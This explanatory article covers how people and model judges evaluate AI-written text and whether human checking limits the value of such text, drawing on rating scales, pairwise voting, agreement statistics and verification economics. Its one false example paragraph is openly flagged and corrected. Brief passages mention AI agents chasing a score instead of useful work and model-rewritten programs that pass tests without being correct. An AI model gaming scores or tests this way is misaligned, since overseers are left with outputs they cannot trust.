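# Human evaluation of AI-generated text as generation quality improves

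## How people judge machine-written text, and how their judgements are measured

In human evaluation of machine-generated text, people called raters read a computer system's output and record their judgements of it under a set procedure. Researchers use it to compare systems that translate, summarise, answer questions or hold a conversation. Developers also use it to decide whether a new version is fit to release, and to train models on what readers prefer. Raters may be lay people with no special skill in the subject or experts, such as nurses who assess machine-written reports from an intensive care unit.

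Most procedures for judging machine-written text date from a time when readers could often see at a glance that a sentence was broken. Language models now write text that is nearly always grammatical and usually acceptable, so scores bunch at the top of the scale, and a common measure of agreement between raters can drop even when they are as careful as before.

### Quality and correctness

A text can be good and wrong at once. Consider this paragraph:

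> Alexander Fleming discovered penicillin in London in 1928, after he noticed that a mould had killed the bacteria on a dish in his laboratory. He purified the substance within the year, and by 1930 his hospital was giving it to patients with blood poisoning. In 1945 he shared the Nobel Prize in medicine with Howard Florey and Ernst Chain.

The middle sentence is false. Fleming never managed to purify penicillin. Florey and Chain's group at Oxford did so around 1940, and first gave it to a patient with blood poisoning in 1941. A reader who does not know this history has no reason to suspect an error, because the grammar is sound and the story runs in a sensible order.

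Quality is how well readers think a text reads and serves its purpose. Correctness is whether the text is true, follows from its sources and does what the user asked. The paragraph does well on quality but fails on correctness, and readers can't tell from its wording that it fails.

Judgements of quality and correctness also differ in what a rater needs. Belz, Mille and Thomson (2025), in *The QCET Taxonomy of Standard Quality Criterion Names and Definitions*, sorted 111 criteria from published evaluations, partly by what the evaluator compares the text with. A rater needs only the text to judge fluency, but also needs the original to judge whether a paraphrase keeps its meaning, and a source of knowledge outside the system to judge factual truth. A rater can therefore judge quality in roughly the time it takes to read the text, but needs more time to check correctness.

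Belz and colleagues also distinguish criteria by whether anyone can state what a perfect text would be. For criteria based on countable errors, a perfect text has no errors of that kind. (They call this whole group "correctness", including spelling and grammar, which is wider than the sense above.) Other criteria, such as fluency, have no stateable maximum, since a text without a single clumsy phrase might still read better with a different word. As systems improve, error counts can fall almost to zero, and they then no longer separate one system from another. A criterion without a maximum can still do so, though it rests on taste.

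The name of a criterion is a poor guide to what raters judged, which depends on the question they were asked. Belz and colleagues compare three papers that all report "fluency". One barely defines it, another defines it as being grammatical, and the third as being both grammatical and logical. An earlier survey of 165 papers found more than 200 names for 71 distinct criteria. In another case, researchers reported "naturalness" after asking raters whether a native speaker could have produced the sentence. The two differ, because a sentence a native speaker could produce may still seem odd in a recipe.

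Researchers seem to have shifted their attention from quality towards correctness. In *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026) used language models to extract the evaluation methods of 3,334 papers on text generation from 2020 to 2025, and had people check samples of the result. In papers on summarisation, human evaluations increasingly cover omissions and factual truth, and cover fluency less. Fluency also declined sharply as a criterion in papers on dialogue, which Yang and colleagues suggest is probably because modern models are fluent anyway.

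### Rating scales

In the simplest procedure, a rater reads one text and gives it a number. Shimorina and Belz (2021) distinguish two versions in *The Human Evaluation Datasheet 1.0*, a form on which researchers record how they ran an evaluation. A rater may answer a question such as "How fluent is this text?" on a scale from 1 to 5, or state how much they agree that "This text is fluent". Some experimenters use a slider with 100 positions instead. The experimenters then average the numbers for each system.

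Ratings are quick to collect and work for any criterion. They also give an absolute level, so a system can be scored without comparing it with another. However, a score of 3 for accuracy does not show which sentence was wrong. And a lay rater who scores the penicillin paragraph for accuracy without sources can only report whether it sounds accurate.

Rating scales also register little improvement once scores are near the maximum. In *Retell, Reward, Repeat* (2026), a study of machine-retold stories, annotators rated how logical human and machine stories were. The average was 2.7 out of 3, so a system that wrote more logical stories could hardly have scored much higher.

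Another weakness of scores is that raters differ on what a "4" means. For this reason, scores were dropped altogether from what became the best-known public ranking of language models.

### Pairwise comparison

*Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes a website where visitors type any request, receive answers from two models side by side, and vote for the better one before seeing the models' names. Chiang and colleagues asked visitors to choose between two answers because anyone can do that, whereas they saw little hope of getting so many people to grade by one standard. By January 2024 the site had collected about 240,000 votes from some 90,000 users.

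Votes on pairs do not yet make a ranking, least of all when some pairs have met only a few times. The usual remedy is the Bradley-Terry model, which according to *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) goes back to Zermelo in 1929 and takes its name from Bradley and Terry, who rediscovered it in 1952. It gives every system a positive number, its strength, and sets the chance that system A beats system B at

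P(A beats B) = strength of A / (strength of A + strength of B)

Suppose A beats B in 75 of 100 comparisons, and B beats C in 75 of 100. Strengths of 9 for A, 3 for B and 1 for C fit both results, since 9/(9 + 3) and 3/(3 + 1) both equal 0.75. The same strengths imply that A would beat C in 9/(9 + 1), or 90%, of comparisons, though nobody has compared A with C.

Chiang and colleagues write the same model with scores s, which are the logarithms of the strengths:

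P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(s_B − s_A))

If two systems have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of winning a vote. A lead of one point raises the chance to 73%, and a lead of two raises it to 88%. Real votes don't match these percentages exactly, so a program searches for the scores that make the actual votes most probable. The predictions depend only on the differences between scores, so Chiang and colleagues fix one model's score at zero. Their site showed closely matched pairs more often because votes on those pairs are more informative, and they weighted the votes to correct for the imbalance.

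According to *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), the scores are valid only if the comparisons come from an unbiased sample and a chain of comparisons links every system to every other.

Side-by-side comparison is good at revealing small differences between texts that would each get a 4 if rated separately. But it doesn't measure how good either text is in absolute terms. Two equally good systems each win half their comparisons, whether both are excellent or both are terrible. If both answers repeat the same false date, choosing between them can't reveal the error. If only the better-written answer contains the false date, a reader who doesn't check it may well choose that answer.

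Chatbot Arena reduces the first of these problems by letting people vote that "both are bad". *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed 1.26 million votes from May 2023 to August 2024, all on pairs of models whose versions never changed. For the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, from an average of 17.1%. The share rose in all fourteen pairs that were compared often in both 2023 and 2024, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall. Relative judgements were stable in 2024, when the stronger model's share of the votes that named a winner showed no trend.

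The rise remained when Chen and colleagues allowed for the language, content and difficulty of the requests, in case people had started to ask harder questions. It also appeared within the same voter over time, although they could identify voters only by network address, which several people may share. They cannot tell whether readers raised their standards or learned to spot more flaws, and they count both as becoming pickier. Either way, readers judged text of the same quality more harshly over time. They estimate that an average model of August 2024 would score 78% against an average model of May 2023, yet "both are bad" made up 19.4% of all votes in May 2023 and 20.6% in August 2024. That share alone would not have shown that the models had improved.

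Chen and colleagues partly corrected for the drift by estimating its monthly rate from other models' pairs and subtracting that from each model's own rate, which cut the average rise from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. An evaluator can do something similar by including a few old texts in every new round and comparing the new scores with theirs.

### Error marking, rubrics and claims

Ratings and votes both record an impression of the whole text. Other procedures make the rater take it apart.

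In error marking, the rater marks each faulty stretch of text and labels the error's type and severity. The evaluator then adds up the marks, usually giving serious errors more points. Shimorina and Belz list two related methods. In one, raters count a single kind of fault, such as facts that contradict the source. In the other, they correct the text until they would be happy to give it to a client, and a program measures the edits. On the penicillin paragraph, a historian of medicine would mark two stretches of the middle sentence as serious factual errors. These marks show where and how the text fails, which a rating of 3 does not.

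*Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a guide to measures of agreement, describes the common way to compare two raters' error marks, which is to treat one rater's marks as the answer key and score the other's against them. Under exact matching, two raters who noticed the same error but began the underline one word apart count as disagreeing. Raters also have nothing to underline when a fact is missing or a text is merely dull. If a rater marks nothing, the text may have no errors or the rater may not have known enough to find them, and the data look the same in both cases.

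A rubric is a list of specific criteria, often with points attached, written before raters read the text. For a question about who gave medicine penicillin, a rubric might award two points for Fleming's discovery in 1928, three for crediting the Oxford group with the purification, and one for the date of the first patient. The paragraph above would score two out of six. A rubric catches omissions, which error marking tends to miss. An expert also has to write the list only once, and less skilled raters can then apply it many times. But a rubric can't catch errors its writer didn't foresee. If the text contained an invented quotation from Fleming and no criterion mentioned quotations, the text would lose no points. Each new question also needs a new rubric, so rubrics don't work for a site where visitors type whatever they like, unless a person or a program writes one for each question as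 it arrives.

Checking a text claim by claim is the most direct test of correctness. The rater splits the text into factual claims, looks for evidence on each, marks it as supported, contradicted or impossible to settle, and reports the share that are supported. The penicillin paragraph contains about five claims: the discovery in London in 1928, the mould on the dish, the purification within a year, the treatment of patients by 1930, and the shared prize. Three are supported, so the text scores 60%.

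The result of checking a text claim by claim depends on what counts as evidence. *The Illusion of a Perfect Metric* (Oliva, Correia and colleagues, 2025) describes an automated version, Tonic Validate, which extracts the claims from a system's answer and computes the share that it can trace to the documents the system received. This measures faithfulness to the source, so a false claim that Fleming purified penicillin in 1929 passes if the source contains the same error. The percentage also counts a wrong date and a fatal dosing error equally, unless the evaluator adds weights, and it does not detect a text that misleads by combining true statements. For a person, checking claims is probably the slowest of these procedures, since each one has to be researched.

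Evaluators can also measure what readers do instead of asking for their judgements. Shimorina and Belz include reading speed, answers to comprehension questions and success at a task that depends on the text among such measures. These come closest to measuring how useful a text is, though task success also depends on the reader and the task.

### Automatic scores

Human reading is slow and expensive, so for about two decades the main substitute was a program that counts shared words. BLEU, introduced in 2002 for translation, and ROUGE, introduced in 2004 for summaries, compare the machine's text with a reference written by a person and reward runs of words that occur in both. This method rests on the assumption that a text closer to the reference is better. Even early on, the assumption failed for paraphrases such as "the drug failed" and "the medicine did not work", which share only the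 word "the". Still, when systems were weak, most departures from the reference were mistakes, so the counts were a usable measure of quality. They became less reliable as systems improved. Oliva and colleagues cite 2017 work by Novikova and colleagues, in which such metrics could identify poor systems but struggled to tell middling output from good. They also cite Goyal, Li and Durrett, who found in 2022 that readers preferred summaries by GPT-3, a language model of that time, while reference-based metrics scored them lower. Once a system writes better than its reference, further improvement can lower its score by moving its text away from the reference. These metrics remain common even though the reasoning behind them has weakened. Yang and colleagues found BLEU in 81.5% of the machine translation papers in their sample.

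The newer substitute for human judges is the model judge, a language model that takes one or two texts with written instructions and returns a score or a preference. Model judges have their own biases, which researchers try to measure and correct. Yang and colleagues found that model judges appeared in 46% of the 2025 papers, up from less than 1% before 2023, while human evaluation appeared in 43%.

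### Agreement, and why it can fall as texts improve

Whatever the procedure, a judgement that changes with the person who makes it is of limited use. Evaluators therefore give the same texts to two or more raters and measure how often they agree. The raw percentage flatters them, since two people who approve nearly everything will agree most of the time without reading a word. Kappa, which Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this:

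kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often the raters would agree if each gave their usual share of "good" and "bad" ratings at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

If two raters agree on 80 of 100 texts and each calls half the texts good, chance agreement is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.50, and kappa is (0.80 − 0.50)/0.50 = 0.60. If each instead calls 85 texts good and they still agree on 80, chance agreement rises to 0.85 × 0.85 + 0.15 × 0.15 = 0.745, and kappa falls to (0.80 − 0.745)/0.255, or about 0.22.

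Measured reliability can fall merely because most texts have become acceptable, even if the raters have not got any worse. If two raters each misjudge about 11% of texts, independently of each other, their verdicts will give a kappa of about 0.60 when half the texts are good, but 0.22 when 95% are good.

*From Judgments to Issues* (2026), a paper on extracting legal reasoning from court decisions, traces this "kappa paradox" to Feinstein and Cicchetti in 1990. The paradox now appears regularly in evaluations of AI writing. In *Retell, Reward, Repeat*, most of the stories were logical, and kappa was 0.18 although the annotators agreed 80% of the time, which is very close to the invented example. In *From Judgments to Issues*, the paradox occurred on rating scales where nearly all of the two annotators' scores fell into one category. The same pair reached weighted kappas of 0.91 and 0.85 on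 a measure where their counts were well spread. In *RupeeBias* (2026), an audit of economic advice from language models in India, validators found nearly all the translations into Hinglish acceptable, so the researchers left kappa out as uninformative.

They reported a different coefficient, the prevalence-adjusted bias-adjusted kappa (PABAK), which depends only on observed agreement and the number of categories. The other two teams used Kilem Gwet's coefficient, which estimates chance agreement differently. The last row uses AC1, its version for unordered categories. The choice of coefficient matters a good deal, as the two cases above show.

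| | Each rater calls 50 of 100 texts good | Each rater calls 85 of 100 texts good |
|---|---|---|
| Texts both call good | 40 | 75 |
| Texts both call bad | 40 | 5 |
| Texts they disagree on | 20 | 20 |
| Kappa | 0.60 | 0.22 |
| PABAK | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.60 | 0.73 |

From the same verdicts, an evaluator could report that reliability collapsed, held steady or improved, depending on which of the three coefficients they use. The low kappa reflects a real weakness, however. In the left-hand case, both raters reject 40 of the 60 texts that at least one of them rejects. In the right-hand case, both reject only 5 of 25. These raters are therefore poor at finding a few bad texts among many good ones, and kappa is the only one of the three coefficients that shows this. The safest course is to publish the counts themselves.

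Agreement coefficients show how consistently raters apply a scheme, but, as James points out, not whether they are measuring what they mean to measure. Two lay raters who both pass the penicillin paragraph agree completely, yet both can be wrong. James adds that tight deadlines can raise agreement because hurried raters rely on the same superficial cues, and that low agreement sometimes reflects a text that really does allow two readings. Researchers disagree about how far expert raters differ from crowd workers in these respects.

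### The question that divides the four views

A language model can write in seconds what a person needs minutes to read and perhaps hours to verify. Researchers disagree about whether checking therefore limits what AI writing is worth. Some think human checking becomes the scarce resource, because text keeps getting easier to produce while careful reading does not get easier. Others reply that checking can still take less effort than writing, since an answer is often easier to confirm than to find. A third group expects models to do most of the judging, with people mainly checking that the model judges are sound. Others still regard expert human judgement as the standard, but think it needs better methods than most evaluations now use.

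## The view that human checking becomes the scarce resource

A company can double the text it produces by renting more computers, but doubling the careful reading takes twice as many hours from people who know the subject. People who hold this view therefore expect the value of AI writing to depend mostly on how much of it someone competent has checked.

### Writing as a filter

In 2023 the science fiction magazine Clarkesworld stopped accepting stories because so many of them came from language models. As far as the editors could tell, many senders had pasted the magazine's guidelines into a chatbot and submitted the result. *AI-Generated Text and the Detection Arms Race* (2026), an essay by the security expert Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders, opens with this example. They write that such a submission system "relied on the difficulty of writing and cognition to limit volume". They see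 the same flood in letters to newspapers, comments to lawmakers, court filings by people without lawyers, job applications and conference papers, and in each case the recipients can't keep up. Some institutions stopped taking submissions, as Clarkesworld did for a time, while others, including academic journals, now use AI to help with the reading.

Schneier and Sanders point out that wealthy people could always hire someone to polish a letter or an application, and they welcome AI that gives everyone else the same help. But honest use also increases the amount of text, so their point about volume doesn't depend on fraud.

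Laborious writing also told the recipient something. Length, polish and coherence used to be rough signs of effort, as the economists Fahn and Li observe, and a manager could often spot weak work by its looks. Now that anyone can produce a fluent memo cheaply, firms pay what they call an "evaluation tax": somebody has to spend time finding out whether the memo is true. The economist Tom Cunningham (2025), in *LLM verification*, sketches the same idea as a formula. A reader wants to know a text's quality, q, but sees only q + p, where p is polish. As long as good work tends to be polished work, the sum is a reliable guide. If everyone's polish is high, readers learn less from the sum and rely more on the author's reputation. (Cunningham himself expects models to make checking cheaper too, which would push the other way.)

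The person who saves time is often not the one who does the checking. *AI Debt* (2026), a preprint, lists judges, teachers, reviewers and managers among those who check and correct what a writer passed on too soon. An author structures an argument once, but every later reader who wants to verify it has to reconstruct it, according to *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation* (2026). If a writer saves two hours by sending an unchecked memo to twelve colleagues, and each spends 20 minutes checking it, the checking takes four hours in total and the office loses two hours overall.

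### Economic models of verification

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) make the most ambitious economic version of the argument in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*. They argue that the cost of automating a task falls as computing power and recorded knowledge grow, while the cost of verifying the result falls much more slowly because it depends on human time and experience. As a result, machines can cheaply do a growing range of work that people can't afford to check. They conclude that "human verification bandwidth" limits economic growth more than intelligence does. They think chat, images and short pieces of code caught on first because users can judge them in seconds.

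They also expect the supply of good checkers to shrink. Junior staff learn to recognise bad work by doing routine work, which firms automate first. Firms have a reason to use unchecked output because they keep the gains while others bear much of the harm.

This is a theory, and its conclusion depends on verification remaining limited by human time. Catalini and colleagues name developments that would ease that limit, such as tools that condense what an AI system did into signals an expert can read quickly. They distrust using AI to check AI because both may share the same blind spots.

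A smaller model shows how checking can fall short even when nobody is careless or misled. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, consider a worker who can do a task by hand, hand it to an AI system, or hand it over and check the result. In their illustrative settings the worker gets 75% of tasks right and the AI system 65%. The worker gains 8 points from a success and loses 6 from a failure. The employer has more at stake, with 14 points to gain and 12 to lose, but bears only 0.3 of the worker's effort. Suppose a task done by hand costs the worker 2.5 points of effort, while the AI system costs nothing to use. Each worker then does best as follows:

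| | Tasks done correctly | Worker's average result | Employer's average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either worker, without AI | 75% | 2.0 | 6.75 |
| Weak checker, who uses AI and checks nothing | 65% | 3.1 | 4.9 |
| Strong checker, who uses AI and checks | 80% | 4.0 | 8.5 |

In this invented example, the weak checker would catch only 17% of the AI system's errors even at full effort, so checking isn't worth the trouble. The strong checker would catch 67%. Both workers are better off with AI, but the employer gains when the strong checker uses it and loses when the weak checker does. The pattern depends only on the employer having more to lose from an error than the worker does.

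Economists do not agree that firms left to themselves will verify too little. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) models owners who pay for verification to keep AI agents doing useful work instead of chasing a score. If all firms verify more, production expands, wages rise, and each owner earns less from verification than expected. As long as firms share no common risk, a small coordinated cut in verification would leave society better off. However, moving a little money from AI capacity to verification also raises welfare in the model. This supports the claim that firms may spend too much on AI relative to verification, even where they don't spend too little on verification itself. That claim is narrower than the one Catalini and colleagues make.

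### A fixed step limits the whole

Suppose a report takes 8 hours to draft and 2 hours to check. If a language model cuts drafting to 15 minutes, the total time falls from 10 hours to 2.25, and output rises to about 4.4 times its original level. Even if drafting were instant, output could rise to only 5 times that level, because each report would still take 2 hours to check.

| Drafting | Checking | Reports in a 40-hour week | Gain |
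|---|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | 2 hours | 4 | – |
| 15 minutes | 2 hours | 17.8 | 4.4 times |
| none | 2 hours | 20 | 5 times |
| 15 minutes | 4 hours | 9.4 | 2.4 times |
| none | 4 hours | 10 | 2.5 times |

The last two rows allow for the extra time it can take to check a draft someone else wrote. A person who receives a report from a machine hasn't already opened the sources and noticed which figures looked doubtful, as a person who wrote it would have. If checking takes 4 hours instead of 2, nearly half the gain disappears.

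Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, identifies this as Amdahl's law, the rule from computer design that the part of a job a tool can't speed up limits the speedup of the whole. He applies it to figures from OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), in which experts compared the work of models and professionals on 220 tasks from 44 occupations. Professionals took an average of 404 minutes per task, and experts took 109 minutes to assess a model's attempt. GPT-5, then a leading model, produced its attempt 90 times faster than the professional. But if an expert reviews the attempt and redoes the task whenever the attempt isn't better than the professional's version, the whole process is only 1.12 times faster, or 1.39 times faster with repeated attempts by the model.

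Most of that loss comes from redoing failed work, and newer models fail less often. GPT-5's attempts won 39% of the time. If experts accepted 80% of attempts, the same formula would give a gain of about 2.1 times. At 100%, the gain would reach its maximum of 3.6 times, because the 109 minutes of review would remain.

That limit is probably somewhat too low. The graders' 109 minutes included ranking the attempts and justifying their choices. Patwardhan and colleagues also leave out the time someone would spend reviewing the professional's own work. If that also took 109 minutes, the limit would rise to about 4.5 times, still far below 90.

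Checking time also varies more than these averages suggest. *Managing Verification Debt* (2026) points out that in research, a brief answer may contain an assumption that takes days to investigate, while a long summary of familiar material may be easy to assess. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) separates tasks by whether a program can check the result. Human effort hardly grows with the amount of work for routine bug fixes, which have tests, but it grows in proportion for standard reports, because a person still has to read each one.

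The same limit applies when machines do the checking. *VEX-Bench* (2026), a study of machine-written misinformation, found that the cheapest models produced an article for about 0.1 cents, while fact-checking it with an AI agent that searched the web cost over 20 cents. At exactly 20 cents per check, $100 pays for writing and checking about 498 articles, and it would pay for only 500 if writing were free. These figures support the claim that checking costs more than writing, but they don't show that people have to do the checking, since 20 cents is still far less than a human fact-checker would cost.

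### Rare errors take longer to find

Better models make fewer mistakes, but this reduces readers' work only if they read less. If a careful reading takes 20 minutes and one document in 10 is faulty, a reader spends 200 minutes on average for each faulty document found. If one in 200 is faulty, the average rises to 4,000 minutes, or about 67 hours. These figures assume that the reader catches every faulty document. A reader who misses half of them needs twice as long to find each one.

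Checking only some of the claims in each document saves time, but it works less well as documents get longer. *More Claims, Less Evidence* (2026) shows that when a document has more true claims and the same number of false ones, it is more likely to pass such a check, and the reader learns less from the pass.

Suppose half of all documents are clean, the other half contain two false claims each, and a reader checks five claims chosen at random. If each document has 20 claims, a bad document passes 55% of the time, and a document that passes has a 64% chance of being clean. If each has 100 claims, a bad document passes 90% of the time, and a document that passes has only a 53% chance of being clean, compared with 50% before any checking. The reader has to check more claims in the longer document to learn as much.

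### Selection is only as good as the judge

A writer can now generate a hundred drafts with little effort, but someone still has to recognise the best one. Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, use this case to measure what they call the "verification gap". They observe that language models have improved most on tasks with an easy and reliable check, such as running a program or confirming a formal proof by computer. For other tasks, they argue, developers have only substitutes, such as human raters and model judges.

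Their formula for the average gain from choosing among N drafts is

gain = ρ × E[max of N]

The gain is how far the chosen draft's true quality lies above the average draft's, in standard deviations, the usual measure of spread. The correlation between the judge's scores and true quality, ρ, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one who picks at random. E[max of N] is how many standard deviations the highest of N random values from a bell curve lies above the mean, on average, which is about 2.51 for 100 drafts. The gain shrinks by the factor ρ because a draft that gets a very high score is usually good but also helped by errors in the judge's scoring, which don't make the draft any better.

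If a judge's scores have a correlation of 0.5 with true quality, picking the top-scored of 100 drafts gains 0.5 × 2.51, or about 1.25 standard deviations, over the average draft. If drafts average 60 points with a standard deviation of 10, this judge ends up with a draft worth about 72.5 points on average, and a perfect judge with one worth about 85. A perfect judge would need only about six drafts to reach 72.5, while the weaker judge would need roughly two million to reach 85.

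A person who spends 20 minutes reading each draft needs 33 hours to judge 100 drafts. A better judge, with a correlation of 0.8, would do nearly as well with ten drafts, which take a little over three hours. Once drafts cost almost nothing, improving the judge is worth more than generating more drafts.

The formula requires that the drafts be independent, that true quality and the judge's scores together follow a bell-shaped distribution, and that the judge always take the top scorer. Reddy M and Karmakar tested it where they could measure correctness by running programs, and its numerical predictions were inaccurate. In an artificial test, a judge with a correlation of about 0.50 achieved only 0.32 of a perfect judge's result with 4,096 candidates. Real model judges with a correlation of only about 0.12 achieved 0.74 of it with 32 candidates, because they were good at picking out the best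 answers even though their scores were poor overall. A version of the formula that uses rankings instead of raw scores predicted the results of real model judges with a median error of about 4%. In all their tests, more accurate judges did get better results from additional candidates, so that part of the claim is safer.

Their remedy is for AI systems to make predictions that events can prove wrong, rather than for humans to read more. They count human raters among the checks that fail when a system produces enough candidates, since some bad candidates will happen to please the rater. Their work is therefore better evidence that sound checking is scarce than that human checking is scarce.

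### When rare errors justify less checking

The main reply is that when errors become rare, an unread text does less harm on average. If one document in 200 is faulty instead of one in 10, and each fault does as much harm as before, the expected harm from an unread document falls to a twentieth of what it was. An office can then reasonably read fewer of them.

If a reader takes 20 minutes per document, reading every document is worthwhile only if a missed fault would do enough damage to justify the time spent finding it. When one document in 10 is faulty, finding a fault takes an average of 200 minutes, and this rises to 4,000 minutes when only one in 200 is faulty.

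Lijo works this out for a worker who can also choose how long to check. Let κ be the average time it takes to find a fault that is there, R the cost of repairing it before the text goes out, and c the cost of dealing with it afterwards. Checking is worthwhile only if the share of faulty drafts is above

κ / (c − R)

If it takes 5 minutes to find a fault, 10 to repair it and 600 to deal with it later if it is missed, the threshold is 5/590, or about 0.85%. Under his assumptions, a worker who knows the error rate checks for about 12 minutes when 10% of drafts are faulty, and for less than one minute when 1% are. In both cases, 0.85% of the texts go out with a fault. A better model saves this worker time but doesn't make the finished work more accurate until errors are so rare that the worker stops checking.

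The reply is convincing when errors do little harm and are independent of each other. If a weekly events newsletter occasionally gives the wrong room, a few people lose ten minutes, and no editor should spend 67 hours to prevent it. The reply is not convincing for a leaflet on drug doses, where one wrong figure could kill a patient. The overall error rate does not distinguish these cases. When experts graded the severity of GPT-5's losing attempts in GDPval, the most common verdict was "acceptable but subpar", but about 3% of the failures were catastrophic, such as a wrong diagnosis. GDPval's speed figures do not account for the harm such mistakes would cause.

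Improvement may also remove the least harmful errors first. If one document in 10 contains an error that wastes an hour, the average loss is 6 minutes per document. The average is the same if only one document in 200 contains an error but that error wastes 20 hours.

Independence matters because shared errors occur together. If 1,000 letters have independent errors at a rate of one in 200, an office might expect five separate mistakes, which it can correct one by one. If there is instead a one-in-200 chance that all 1,000 letters give the same wrong deadline, the average is the same, but the office will usually see no errors and occasionally have to deal with 1,000 missed deadlines at once.

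Anyone who wants to check less also has to know how rare the errors are. Lijo notes that, as a rule of thumb, showing with 95% confidence that the error rate is below q takes about 3/q documents, all checked and found free of errors. Showing that the rate is below one in 10 takes 29 documents. Showing that it is below one in 200 takes 598, or about 200 hours of reading at 20 minutes each, and the result applies only to that kind of task. This is worthwhile for a firm that produces 100,000 similar documents, which would take over 33,000 hours to read, but not for someone who needs only fifty.

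Even when the error rate is known, the person who decides whether to check may not be the one who bears the consequences of mistakes. In Lijo's example, a fault takes up 600 minutes once the text has gone out. If the writer loses only 60 of those minutes and the recipients lose the rest, the writer's threshold for checking rises from 0.85% to 5/50, or 10%. At error rates between those two thresholds, the writer saves time by sending the text unchecked, although checking it would save time overall.

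## The view that checking can stay cheaper than producing

In Lijo's example, finding a fault takes five minutes, so checking is worthwhile only if more than 0.85% of drafts are faulty. If it took five seconds, the threshold would fall to about 0.014%, and the writer would have good reason to check nearly everything. People who expect checking to keep taking less effort than producing think many checks can be that quick, either because the task allows it or because someone has prepared the check in advance. For papers that AI writes in minutes, the software researcher Martin Monperrus proposes the rule "never pair an infinite producer with a finite checker", and he wants their verification to be automated too.

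### Hard to find, easy to check

The idea is much older than language models. *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (Cook, 2024) gives the standard example from cryptography. If someone multiplies two 1,000-digit prime numbers and publishes only the product, nobody can in practice recover the primes, but a computer can check a proposed answer in a split second. Since the 1970s, computer scientists have used the name NP for the class of yes-or-no problems whose proposed solutions are quick to check. Most believe that some of these problems are harder to solve than to check, though nobody has proved it.

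If checking is that easy, an unreliable model does little harm. A model that finds the right answer once in ten attempts needs ten attempts on average, and a program can discard the wrong ones with almost no computation.

Jason Wei, an AI researcher, applied the idea to current models in a 2025 essay, *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*. A sudoku takes a lot of trial and error, but a finished grid is trivial to check. A team of engineers may need years to write the code behind a site like Instagram, while any visitor can quickly see whether it works. (The visitor can't see whether it stores passwords safely, so the quick check covers only part of what the engineers had to get right.)

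Wei acknowledges that checking is sometimes as hard as producing, or harder. To check the sum of two 900-digit numbers, a person more or less has to add them again. Fact-checking every statement in an essay can take longer than writing it. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in a few seconds, but finding out whether it is good for people would take years.

A quick check of prose usually confirms a particular fault, which someone has to find first. A reader can confirm in a minute that a date is false, and this proves that the article contains an error, but no check that short can prove that the article contains no errors.

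### What makes a check cheap

Wei lists five conditions that make a task verifiable: people agree on what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, many solutions can be checked at once, the result closely tracks a solution's real quality, and the check can rank solutions instead of only passing or failing them. He wrote the list to explain which tasks developers can easily train AI systems to do, since training requires scoring a very large number of attempts. His "verifier's law" is that ease of training is proportional to how verifiable the task is. His best example is AlphaEvolve, a Google system that proposes solutions and keeps those with the best scores. It can look for the smallest hexagon that holds 11 hexagons of a given size, because a program can measure every attempt.

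The same conditions largely determine how much work is left for a human reader. The three that matter most are an agreed truth, a fast test and little noise. Speed can't make up for noise when good solutions are rare. Suppose a test takes one second, passes every good draft and passes 5% of the bad ones. If half of 100 drafts are good, about 95% of the passing drafts are good. If only one is good, about five bad drafts pass with it, so only about one in six passing drafts is good.

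People can also create an easy check where there was none. Wei's examples are an answer key for a mathematics competition and a set of tests for a programming exercise. Someone has to do the work of creating the check once, but it can then be used for every later attempt. There are three main ways to do this for text.

### Running tests

A programmer writes down inputs and the outputs they should produce, and a computer runs the new program on each input. If carefully reading one version takes 30 minutes and writing thorough tests takes five hours, the tests save time after the tenth version. A language model can easily write ten versions in an afternoon.

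Tests cover only the inputs someone thought of, but the program has to work on every input. A program that adds 30 days to a date can pass a hundred tests and still fail on 29 February. The risk grows if the model keeps rewriting the program until it passes, because some versions will pass the tests without being correct.

Very little prose can be tested by running it, as code can. A new employee can follow installation instructions to see whether they work, and an analyst can recalculate the figures in a report from the spreadsheet behind them, but the rest of the report has to be checked another way.

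### Formal proof

A mathematical proof can establish more than tests can, because it covers every case. In a proof assistant such as Lean, someone writes the theorem and its proof in a programming language, and a small program checks that each step follows from the ones before it under fixed rules. If the proof passes and the file contains no gaps or added assumptions, the theorem as written is true, regardless of who or what wrote the proof or how long it is.

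Lean can accept a proof of the wrong statement, because the formal version may not match what was intended. The twin prime conjecture is that there are infinitely many primes p for which p + 2 is also prime. A correct formal version is that for every number N there is a p larger than N such that p is prime and p + 2 is prime. A careless version is that for every N there is a p larger than N such that, *if* p is prime, then p + 2 is prime. The careless version is trivially true, because any p that isn't prime satisfies the condition. Lean would accept a short proof of it, but that proof would establish nothing about twin primes.

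A person therefore has to check that the formal statement, including its definitions, means the same as the prose version. The statement is usually far shorter than the proof, but experts still get it wrong. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) describes how a team wrote 50 theorem statements from a leading journal in Lean by hand, reviewed them, and then had language models search the files for mistakes. The models found a real mistake in the formal version of 11 statements. In seven more cases, they found that the published paper had left out an assumption, mostly a trivial one, without which the theorem was false. People confirmed and fixed these problems, and nobody has reported another since the release. By 2 October 2026, AI systems had produced accepted Lean proofs for 40 of the 50 statements. FormalConjectures, a much larger collection,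 had 3,604 statements by that date and had received 511 corrections of this kind.

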